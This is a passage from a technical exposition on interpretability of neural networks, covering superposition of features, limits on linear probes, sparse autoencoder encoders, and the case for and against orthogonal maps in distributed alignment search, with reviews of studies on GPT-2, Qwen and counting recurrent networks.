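Excluding a few hundred other features barely weakens the reading of the target feature, but excluding nearly as many as there are dimensions makes it useless in practice. With 4,096 other features, the distance from the target feature to their span is zero, so no probe vector can isolate it.

### More features than dimensions

Now let the number of features m exceed d, and let B be the matrix whose columns are the probe vectors. The entry of BᵀA in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the amount of feature j that probe i picks up. If the probes isolated every feature, BᵀA would be the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m, meaning m independent rows. But B and A have only d rows each, so BᵀA has rank at most d and cannot equal the identity. An invertible d-by-d map is more limited still, because its d rows give only d probe vectors.

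A particular feature may still be separable if its representation vector lies outside the span of the others. In a crowded layer, the others usually span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. In the pentagon, for example, any two of the other four vectors span the plane.

A researcher can still shield one variable from a limited set of others. Suppose 400 other features differ between base and source in a 4,096-dimensional activation, and the researcher knows the representation vectors of 300 of them. If the directions are random, a probe vector perpendicular to those 300 is only about 4% longer than a₁. With this probe, interference has a 0.1% chance of pushing the reading across the threshold of 0.5, compared with 5% for an orthogonal swap along a₁.

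Choosing probe vectors for all features at once cannot remove all the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive a lower bound from the rank of BᵀA. If every probe reads its own feature at full strength, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least m(m − d)/d. The sum of squared overlaps between the representation vectors has the same minimum, which is 7.5 for the pentagon, so using separate probe vectors cannot lower it.

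A linear readout can go below this floor only by underestimating the features. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout has a total squared error of m − d, which is 3 for the pentagon. But that readout returns only 40% of each feature's true value, so a swap based on it would transfer only 40% of the feature.

### The best probe for one variable

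When some interference is unavoidable, a sensible probe vector b for feature i satisfies b·aᵢ = 1 and minimizes the variance contributed by the other features. If those features vary independently with variance 1, they contribute the sum of (b·aⱼ)² over all j ≠ i. Adding the target's own term, which is fixed at 1, doesn't change which b is best and makes the total bᵀΣb, where Σ = AAᵀ.

To minimise this total subject to b·aᵢ = 1, set the derivative of bᵀΣb − 2λ(b·aᵢ − 1) to zero. This gives Σb = λaᵢ, and the constraint then determines λ:

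b = Σ⁻¹aᵢ/ℓᵢ, with ℓᵢ = aᵢᵀΣ⁻¹aᵢ

The remaining interference has variance 1/ℓᵢ − 1. Borobia and colleagues note that this method is the Capon beamformer of 1969, which uses an array of sensors to receive a signal from one direction while suppressing signals from elsewhere.

Adding a third feature with representation vector a₃ = (0, 1) to the two-feature example shows the compromise at work:

| Probe vector for feature 1 | Picked up from feature 2 | Picked up from feature 3 | Variance of the interference |
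|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| b₁ = (1, −0.75) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| Minimum variance: (1, −0.29) | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

The probe that isolated feature 1 from feature 2 is now the worst of the three, because it picks up so much of feature 3. If feature 3 rarely changed, the best probe would be closer to b₁. Each feature contributes to Σ in proportion to its variance, and noise adds σ² to every diagonal entry. If the target is correlated with other features, Σ should include only the other features and the noise, because otherwise the minimisation could cancel part of the signal.

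For a swap, the relevant variances are those of the difference between source and base, so the best probe vector depends on how the researcher pairs the inputs. An oblique map trained on pairs that differ in 50 other features can learn to ignore those 50, but it is not trained to ignore the rest.

The same solution extends to several variables. If the columns of C are the representation vectors of the swapped variables, the projector is C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΣ⁻¹. Swapping with this projector is equivalent to stretching the space until the variance is equal in every direction, making an orthogonal swap there, and undoing the stretch.

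The gain from using an oblique map instead of an orthogonal swap along aᵢ can be small. There is no gain in the pentagon, because Σ is a multiple of the identity and the minimum-variance probe vector is therefore aᵢ itself. For m random vectors, reading with aᵢ gives an interference variance of about m/d, and the best probe lowers it to about m/d − 1. This halves the variance when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but reduces it by only a tenth when there are ten times as many. An oblique map can do little about thousands of small, unrelated overlaps. It is most useful when a few directions account for most of the interference, for example when the variable has a close neighbour or when the inputs differ in only a few other respects.

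Trained models differ somewhat from the random case. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 sets of vectors, 24 from SAEs and 16 from MLP output weights. With the best linear probes, interference was 0.6% to 20% above the floor, compared with at most 0.05% for random vectors of the same number and dimension. Interference for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model stayed within 0.7% of the floor, so the excess seems to come from what the trained model learned.

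A set of features can be close to the floor and still contain features that are not separable, because the floor applies to an average. For example, a set made of several copies of the same d perpendicular vectors reaches the floor exactly, but no probe can distinguish a feature from its copies. A researcher planning a swap therefore needs to know the overlaps that involve the chosen variable.

### How width grows with the number of active features

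A network may not need exact readings of its features, and only a few features may be active on any input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng study this case in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), where they separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the weighted sum h = Az. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with h gives the feature's value to within a tolerance ε. They derive how many dimensions a layer needs for both to hold for all m features, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

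Up to constants that depend on ε, a width of k² log m is sufficient and a width of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, so the required width grows nearly quadratically with k. If the decoder may be nonlinear, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. One such decoder, basis pursuit, returns the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation.

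With either linear or nonlinear decoding, a layer can store exponentially many features for a given k, but nonlinear decoding allows more of them to be active together. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which by the same formulas would allow about 540 active features with a nonlinear decoder and 38 with a linear one. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, so they are better evidence for the size of the gap between the decoders than for either limit.

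The sufficient width comes from using random vectors as both representation and probe vectors, in a layer wide enough that no two overlap by more than ε/k. The error in a reading then stays within ε, even if all k active features shift it in the same direction. Keeping every overlap this small takes a width proportional to (k/ε)² log m, which is where the square comes from.

The lower bound is harder because it must cover every choice of A and B. Suppose the probes succeed, so that each diagonal entry bᵢ·aᵢ of BᵀA is close to 1. The rank of BᵀA is at most d, but by a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k in absolute value. The same holds within any sufficiently large group of features, because a submatrix cannot have higher rank than the full matrix.

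We now draw a point for each feature and join two points whenever either feature's probe picks up more than ε/k of the other feature. Every group of about m/(4k) points contains at least one joined pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of joined pairs under this condition, and that minimum is large enough that some probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly those k features produces an error above ε, so the probes fail.

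This argument uses only the products bᵢ·aⱼ. A feature's representation vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but not necessarily to their representation vectors. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b*, and let aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. But bᵢ·aⱼ is close to zero when i ≠ j, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ.

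In that network, an orthogonal swap along aᵢ would pick up nine tenths of the change in every other feature, while an oblique swap that reads with bᵢ would pick up almost none of it. But the oblique projector would have a norm of about 10, so it would amplify noise. An orthogonal swap along cᵢ would also give all the probes nearly the right readings, although it would not write the shared component 3a*. A large cosine between two representation vectors therefore does not prove that a rotation must fail.

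Such strongly oblique arrangements require long vectors, as the formula for the projector's norm implies. Garg and colleagues prove that if all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

The quadratic bound applies to the least favourable combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives how often linear readings fail on more typical ones. The derivation fixes the set of active features, draws the representation vectors at random and reads each feature with its own representation vector. As in the earlier estimate for swaps, random signs make the interference grow with √k instead of k. Without noise, all m readings stay within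 ε with probability at least 1 − δ if:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The sufficient width is now proportional to k log m. For 100,000 features with 10 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 1,345 dimensions are enough. The random construction behind the worst-case guarantee needs about 18,400 for the same settings. Noise in the activation also uses up part of the tolerance. In Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

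A swap is less demanding than either guarantee because only the variables under test have to be read correctly. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows 30 active features if all 100,000 readings must be right. If only one reading matters, the factor m drops out of Vompa's derivation and the limit rises to 96. But a swap reads the difference between two activations, and two inputs with k active features each can differ in 2k features, so the limit falls to 48 active features per input. In the worst-case bound, the same doubling roughly quadruples the width required.

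These typical-case guarantees assume random directions, which related features may not have, and Vompa describes the guarantees' connection to how language models work as speculative. For each of their 40 sets of trained vectors, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature has no linear probe that reads it correctly on every combination of inputs, even if the probe's threshold is chosen freely. This number ranged from 13 to 45, and it was 4 to 40 higher for random vectors of the same shape. These are again worst cases, but they suggest that the formula for random directions is somewhat optimistic for real models.

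### Why sparse autoencoders use a nonlinear encoder

An SAE's dictionary usually has more features than the activation has dimensions. By the rank argument, a linear encoder could not return the value of each active feature and zero for each absent one. SAE encoders therefore follow the dot products with a nonlinear step that either sets negative results to zero or keeps only the few largest. In the example of two features stored as z₁ − z₂, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. A ReLU decoder explains 89% when each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, and more when the features are rarer.

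Garg and colleagues prove that adding a single nonlinear step, a bias followed by an increasing activation function such as a ReLU, does not improve the near-quadratic lower bound for yes-or-no features. This step cannot reverse the order of two readings, so if an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can separate the two.

Decoders that get around this limit read the activation several times. Matching pursuit, for instance, finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution and reads the remainder, so the strong feature no longer obscures the weaker ones. Vompa compared SAEs with one-step and iterative encoders on the language model Qwen3-4B by replacing activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose. The loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step encoder and by 0.041 with matching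 pursuit. With 16 rounds of another iterative method, which updates all features together, it rose by 0.132, more than with the one-step encoder.

A swap could use such a decoder to estimate the feature in the source and in the base, then add the difference between the two estimates along a. The rank limit would no longer apply to the reading, but no orthogonal or oblique map can express this swap, because the difference between the estimates is not a linear function of h_source − h_base. The decoder also needs accurate representation vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, training on some combinations of features and testing on others. An iterative decoder with the true vectors classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, with up to 10,000 features. With vectors learned by an SAE, the same decoder did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because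 many of those vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

Their linear probes failed on new combinations for a different reason. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training, a probe for feature 1 can score well by relying partly on feature 2, but then fail when feature 1 occurs with feature 3. With up to 500 features, linear probes reached 83% on new combinations, and an iterative decoder that learned its own vectors reached 92%. An oblique map trained on swaps could fail in the same way, so a fair test needs combinations absent from its training pairs.

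Even a nonlinear decoder cannot separate some combinations of features. Samanta and colleagues studied small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B along opposite directions. An input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 produces the same activation as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. Deleting B's direction from the activation raised the squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046, while shrinking the output weights for B did not affect A. A later layer can thus treat the two features differently even though no linear edit of the activation can. But a swap of A would have to produce different results for those two inputs, which no function of the activation can do because their activations are identical.

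## Reasons for and against requiring orthogonality

Researchers who use DAS restrict the map to rotations, even though an oblique map can often remove more interference. They do so for theoretical and practical reasons, and because of how transformers are built.

### What the theory of causal abstraction allows

The DAS paper's definition of a swap allows any invertible function. Geiger and colleagues note that maps other than rotations would be harder to implement efficiently, so the original reason for using only rotations was convenience.

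The fuller theory behind swaps doesn't require right angles either. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat a network as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A bijective translation describes the same network with new variables, using any function that pairs each complete set of old values with exactly one complete set of new values. A swap exchanges the values of some of the new variables. These variables don't have to form a vector space, so the definition of a swap cannot refer to angles. The paper gives a rotation as a natural example when the variables form a vector space, and requires an orthogonal matrix only when describing DAS.

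What the theory does require is separate control. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the second value. For one-dimensional variables and a linear map, setting variable i to the value v turns the activation h into h + (v − bᵢ·h)aᵢ. Working out both rules gives these conditions:

- The second value replaces the first exactly when bᵢ·aᵢ = 1.
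- The order doesn't matter exactly when b₁·a₂ = 0 and b₂·a₁ = 0, provided that a₁ and a₂ point along different lines.

The angle between a₁ and a₂ matters only if each variable must use the same vector for reading and writing, because the condition b₁·a₂ = 0 then becomes a₁·a₂ = 0. In the earlier example, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we start from a zero activation and use orthogonal projectors along these vectors to set both readings to 1. Setting the first reading and then the second gives (1.24, 0.32), while the reverse order gives (1, 0.8).

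The same problem can arise when researchers train a separate rotation for each variable. Each variable's range is then perpendicular to its own kernel, but the ranges of different variables need not be perpendicular to each other. Two swaps that work well individually may therefore interfere when combined.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that a change of coordinates preserves every possible match between blocks of coordinates and high-level variables if and only if it applies an invertible function to each block separately and then at most reorders the coordinates. Stretching one block tenfold therefore preserves every match, although it changes lengths. A rotation that mixes two blocks can destroy a match, even though it preserves all lengths and angles.

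The counterexample has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1. The new first coordinate is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the second coordinate remains x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, so the operation depends on the network's current state. A linear map that adds one coordinate to another has the same effect. Some changes that mix blocks still preserve a particular match, for example when the added terms cancel. But in general, an orthogonal map and an oblique map that assign different subspaces to the variables are competing hypotheses about the network.

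The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer orthogonal maps. It also doesn't show that unrestricted maps are informative, because their extra freedom can produce false matches.

### Whether independent variables need perpendicular subspaces

The course notes *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) give a common argument for requiring orthogonality, that causal variables are independent and so their subspaces must be orthogonal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "independent" can describe the data, the algorithm or the geometry of the activation.

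Two variables are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. They are causally independent if setting one leaves the other unchanged. The geometric counterpart of causal independence is a direct sum, in which every activation can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace. A direct sum is enough for separate control, because a swap can replace one component and keep the others. The subspaces can be perpendicular but don't have to be, since any two different lines through the origin form a direct sum in the plane.

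Laird's own example shows that a swap doesn't need statistical independence. The task is to decide whether a number lies between two bounds, and the algorithm has one variable for "at or above the lower bound" and another for "at or below the upper bound". No number can fail both tests, so the variables are statistically dependent. A swap can still change one without changing the other. If the base input's number is above its upper bound and the source input's number is below its lower bound, replacing the base's first variable with the source's makes both variables false, a combination that no input produces.

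Statistical independence doesn't determine the angle between representation vectors either. If the "and" network received only inputs with p = q, the two variables would be perfectly correlated, but their representation vectors would still be perpendicular. Two statistically independent features can also have representation vectors with a cosine of 0.6. If both features have variance 1 and we read each with its own representation vector, the readings are z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + z₂, which have a correlation of 0.88. The exact probe vectors b₁ and b₂ give uncorrelated readings, even though the representation vectors aren't perpendicular.

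The toy models support a weaker version of the argument, that training pushes features that are often active together to become closer to orthogonal. This is a claim about what networks learn, so it needs evidence from trained networks.

### Stable inverses and easier training

Rotations have numerical advantages. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so a swap needs no numerical inversion, and rounding errors in the coordinates don't grow when they are mapped back. For a general matrix, how much these errors can grow depends on the condition number κ, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector divided by the smallest. κ is 1 for a rotation but typically in the thousands or more for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random numbers, so a random matrix is a bad starting point for training an oblique map.

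An oblique map can also amplify noise, which an orthogonal projector never does. But a researcher can use a compromise between a rotation and an unrestricted matrix. Any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the coordinate axes, and another rotation or reflection. The software that trains DAS can train the two orthogonal matrices, and inverting the stretch takes one division per coordinate. Limiting the stretch factors then limits the condition number κ.

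A limit on κ also limits how far the variables can overlap and how much a swap can lengthen the difference between two activations. The largest possible cosine between vectors from two different variables is (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), and the largest lengthening factor is (κ + 1/κ)/2:

| Limit on κ | Largest cosine between variables | Largest lengthening by a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rotation) | 0 | 1 |
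| 2 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 5.05 |

A limit of 2 would be enough for the two-feature example and would increase noise by at most 25%. Stability is therefore a good reason to limit how far the map departs from a rotation, but only a weak reason to require an exact rotation.

### Normalisation and the meaning of angles

The transformer architecture gives a stronger reason to treat angles as meaningful. Most current models apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the residual stream. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. A rotation preserves the activation's length, so it doesn't change the number that RMSNorm divides by.

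*SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, uses this fact to rotate a whole model without changing its output. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix. The procedure works as follows:

1. Move the learned scales of each RMSNorm into the weights that read from it, so that RMSNorm only divides by a number.
2. Replace every residual-stream activation h with Qh.
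3. Multiply the weights that read from the stream by Qᵀ, which cancels Q.
4. Multiply the weights that write to the stream by Q, so that each layer's output arrives in the rotated axes and adds correctly to Qh.

*QuaRot* (2024) applies the same symmetry to store models with four bits per number.

A general invertible matrix doesn't work in this procedure. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so RMSNorm divides them by the same number. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm then divides them by different numbers, and no fixed change to the next layer's weights can correct both. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) draws the same distinction when analysing what an outsider can learn about a model's weights. Without normalisation, the weights can cancel any invertible matrix, but with RMSNorm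 the paper's argument works only for orthogonal matrices.

Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling them. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation is no longer a symmetry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as this subtraction followed by RMSNorm. Neighbouring linear layers can absorb the subtraction, which gives the rewritten model full rotational symmetry.

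In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the angle between two vectors is a property of the network, because it stays the same when we rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match. This makes "perpendicular" meaningful and the ordinary dot product a natural choice. It doesn't imply that features are perpendicular, since rotations preserve all angles, not only right angles.

Without normalisation, even the angle between two features may be arbitrary. The hidden layer of the "and" network has no normalisation and no nonlinear step. We can therefore replace the vectors that p and q add to it with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and change the output weights from (1, 1) to (1.28, −0.21). The network still gives the same score on every input, but the cosine between its two feature vectors is now 0.6.

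In this version, no rotation reaches an IIA of 100%. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping V1 should make both variables true, so the network should output "true". It does so only when the weighted sum of its hidden values exceeds 1.8. The results of all orthogonal swaps between these activations lie on a sphere where the highest weighted sum is 1.52, so every orthogonal swap fails on this pair. An oblique swap gives 1.88 and succeeds. DAS finds a perfect match in only one of the two versions, even though both compute the same function from the same two variables.

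The same freedom exists at the output of a language model, between the final normalisation and the weights that turn the activation h into a score for each word. The score for word y is h·γ(y), where γ(y) is the vector for that word. Multiplying h by an invertible matrix S and every γ(y) by the transpose of S⁻¹ leaves all scores unchanged. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angles between directions here, and a researcher who uses those angles must justify a choice of geometry.

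Normalisation also gives a practical reason to prefer orthogonal swaps. An orthogonal swap produces an activation at most 1.41 times as long as the longer of the two original activations, while an oblique swap has no fixed limit. If an oblique swap produces a very long activation, RMSNorm divides by a large number and weakens every other feature that the next layer reads. Limiting κ also reduces this risk.

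### Orthogonality under a different inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example, and two vectors are perpendicular if their inner product is zero. Each oblique map W has an inner product under which its variables are perpendicular:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀWᵀWv = (Wu)·(Wv)

The map W sends each representation vector aᵢ, a column of W⁻¹, to its own coordinate axis. These axes are perpendicular, so ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = aᵢᵀWᵀWaⱼ = 0 for any two different variables. In the two-feature example, WᵀW has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying this matrix by a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) gives (0, 1.25), whose dot product with a₁ = (1, 0) is zero.

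Variables are perpendicular under some inner product exactly when they form a direct sum. Orthogonality restricts them further when we fix the inner product before looking for the variables. DAS fixes it as the ordinary dot product, while training an oblique map amounts to learning the inner product along with the rotation.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose using a causal inner product, under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as a word's language and the gender it expresses can. The paper studies the output layer, where the dot product has no special status. It derives the direction for a concept such as male or female from differences between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king"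 and "queen".

They define the inner product by whitening the output vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and stretching the space until the variance is the same in every direction. If C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, the inner product of two directions γ and γ′ is γᵀC⁻¹γ′.

A concept's output direction γ_W is a probe vector in the terms used for swaps, because its dot product with the activation measures the difference between two words' scores. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product also gives the direction for changing the concept, provided there are enough causally separable concepts to span the space. With whitening, this direction is C⁻¹γ_W. Its ordinary dot product with the output direction of every separable concept is zero, so adding it to the activation changes the intended concept without affecting those concepts. Because γ_W and C⁻¹γ_W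 generally point in different directions, the intervention is oblique in the ordinary geometry of the activation.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), a later paper that uses the same method, reports right angles between related concepts in the language model Gemma. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". This is weak evidence about how the model organises concepts, because whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. The same analysis gives nearly right angles between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. It also gives them for categories made of random objects, and even when random numbers replace the trained output vectors.

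If a model had no more words than dimensions and the words' output vectors were in general position, whitening would make the vectors all perpendicular, apart from a small correction for subtracting the average. Real vocabularies are much larger, but if the whitened vectors have similar lengths, their squared overlaps still add up to nearly the minimum for that many vectors. A typical cosine is then about 1/√d, or 0.022 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. Almost any pair of concepts would therefore be close to 90 degrees apart, so finding such an angle between particular concepts does not confirm a theory about them.

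The objection is to drawing conclusions from right angles after whitening, and whitening may still be useful for swaps. A researcher could whiten the activations and then train an ordinary rotation. The combined map would have no more trainable parameters than DAS but would be oblique in the original space. If a layer contains at most d features, with linearly independent vectors, and the features are uncorrelated, whitening makes their vectors perpendicular whatever the original angles.

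Correlated features are a problem for whitening. If two features have a correlation of r and are uncorrelated with the rest, the cosine between their whitened representation vectors is −r. Whitening would therefore make the vectors of two correlated features non-orthogonal even if the network had stored them at right angles. It would help when the overlap between features is larger than their correlation, and could do harm when the overlap is smaller.

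### Perpendicular blocks with overlap inside them

The best argument for requiring orthogonality is that we can expect variables not to overlap even though features do. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the fact that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word. Such features can overlap with little interference. Features of different variables, such as the previous word and the current position in the text, do occur together, so separating them reduces interference. In the ideal case, the values of each variable overlap within their own subspace, and the subspaces of different variables are perpendicular.

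Huang and Hahn first tested this in a small network that stored 40 features, split into two groups of 20, in 12 dimensions. Each group had one active feature, chosen at random, 75% of the time and none otherwise. After training, each group occupied five dimensions, and features overlapped within a group but were perpendicular to those in the other group.

Even in these small networks, whether groups occupy perpendicular blocks depends on how often their variables are active together and how many dimensions the network has. Two groups overlapped somewhat when each was inactive 75% of the time instead of 25%, so that they were seldom active together. In another experiment, four groups remained largely perpendicular in 12 dimensions, but two of them shared space when the network had only 10.

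To find the blocks in a trained model, Huang and Hahn rotate the activations and divide the coordinates into subspaces. They adjust the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each subspace. Suppose one variable has three possible directions in a horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. With the correct division, the points in the horizontal plane lie along three lines, so most have a close neighbour. A division that mixes the variables spreads the points over a plane, so their nearest neighbours are farther away. Huang and Hahn start with small subspaces of equal size and, during training, merge pairs that still share much information. Unlike DAS, the method needs no hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses.

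The method uses rotations because a general map could reduce every distance by shrinking the space. Huang and Hahn also interpret the distances as estimates of entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged, so lowering the entropy within the subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. But this argument requires only that the map preserve volume, which many oblique maps do. It doesn't apply to DAS, because stretching or shrinking a coordinate has no effect on a swap.

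Training was still difficult with the orthogonality restriction. In the small networks, the rotation often stopped improving while one subspace still mixed two groups, and longer training didn't help. Randomly remixing pairs of poorly separated subspaces did help, but less as the networks grew.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had established which information certain tasks need at certain layers. They swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, each with three ways of scaling the effects, compared with 0.21 for random rotations and 0.56 for the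 best alternative, which grouped features from SAEs.

The results were less uniform than the averages suggest. These are the scores before any adjustment for the size or variance of the subspaces:

| Information | Layer | Huang and Hahn's method | Grouped SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the subject | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Position of the subject | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
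| Name of the subject | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The grouped SAE features did better on both tests at layer 8. Huang and Hahn also chose their method's settings based on its results on these tests, which may make its scores somewhat too favourable.

Another experiment looked for separate subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the prize's field. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Without intervention, it copied about 60% of the time.

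Huang and Hahn then swapped in activations from altered prompts. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the model's knowledge of the person, while replacing only the first mention disrupts copying. When they swapped a 256-dimensional subspace, activations from prompts with both mentions replaced made the model copy every time, and activations from prompts with only the first replaced did not change how often it recalled. Swapping a 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. The alternative methods typically found subspaces that affected both copying and recall.

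These results show that perpendicular subspaces can isolate useful information in language models. Random rotations scored low, which shows that right angles alone don't produce the effect. But the method requires perpendicular subspaces from the start, so its success cannot show that the model's own variables are perpendicular. Huang and Hahn say this assumption may be one reason some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

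Orthogonality also limits the number of subspaces, because perpendicular subspaces must divide the available dimensions among them. The method started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, which allows at most 24 variables per layer in GPT-2 Small, with its 768 dimensions. Smaller subspaces would allow more, but a language model may also use many variables that matter only in certain contexts, such as the carried digit in an addition. Variables from different contexts are rarely active together, so their subspaces may well overlap.

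If this account is right, DAS should work best for variables from the same task that are active on most of the same inputs. These are the variables researchers usually test together. Its errors should come mainly from other variables that share the same space. Huang and Hahn didn't try oblique subspaces, so their experiments don't measure how much those errors matter. Measuring that requires training orthogonal and oblique maps on the same networks.

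## A direct comparison in recurrent networks that count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained orthogonal and oblique maps on the same small networks. The networks read a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and have to answer with the same number of tokens. Nobody labels the quantities, so any number variable a network holds was learned from the sequences alone.

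### One running count or two

Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token for every demonstration token, and finally an end token. The task has three variants:

- **Multi-Object:** there are three kinds of demonstration token, mixed at random, and a separate response token.
- **Single-Object:** there is one kind of demonstration token and a separate response token.
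- **Same-Object:** a single token serves as both demonstration and response.

In the first two variants, each token shows whether the network should count up or down. In Same-Object, the tokens don't show this, so the network has to keep track of whether the trigger has appeared.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector after each. That vector holds everything the network retains about earlier tokens, so it is the natural place to look for a count. Grant and colleagues trained five networks of each of two standard designs, the GRU and the LSTM, on each variant, to more than 99% accuracy. The GRU states had 128 dimensions.

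Two simple algorithms solve the task. Both keep a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Up-Down also keeps one Count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response token, and it stops when Count returns to zero. Up-Up instead keeps a Demo Count and a Resp Count, which only rise, and it stops when they are equal.

The algorithms always give the same output, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base has had three demonstrations and one response, and the source two demonstrations and two responses. A Count swap gives the base the source's Count of 0, so the base should stop immediately. A Demo Count swap gives the base a Demo Count of 2 and leaves its Resp Count at 1, so it should give one more response.

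A swap succeeds only if the network then gets every predictable token right, so stopping one token early is a failure. Given how Grant and colleagues sampled the pairs, changing nothing would score about 8% for Count, because base and source rarely have the same count, and 50% for Phase, because they are in the same phase half the time.

### The linear map and what it leaves out

The linear map in the study is a matrix X with a special form:

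X = (MMᵀ + εI)S

M is a trainable square matrix, ε is 0.1, and S is a trainable diagonal matrix with nonzero entries of either sign. MMᵀ alone can shrink some vectors to zero, but adding εI prevents this, so X always has an inverse. The entries of M start out very small, which makes the part in brackets nearly a multiple of the identity. The first swaps therefore come close to exchanging individual neurons, and training then changes them. The map also adds a trainable vector to the activation before multiplying by X, but this vector cancels in a swap.

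As in DAS, Grant and colleagues trained the map on the outcomes of swaps, using 10,000 examples and keeping the network frozen. They normally tried two swap sizes, 16 coordinates and half of all coordinates, and kept the better result. They trained a separate map for each variable, so the orthogonal maps never had to make Count perpendicular to Phase.

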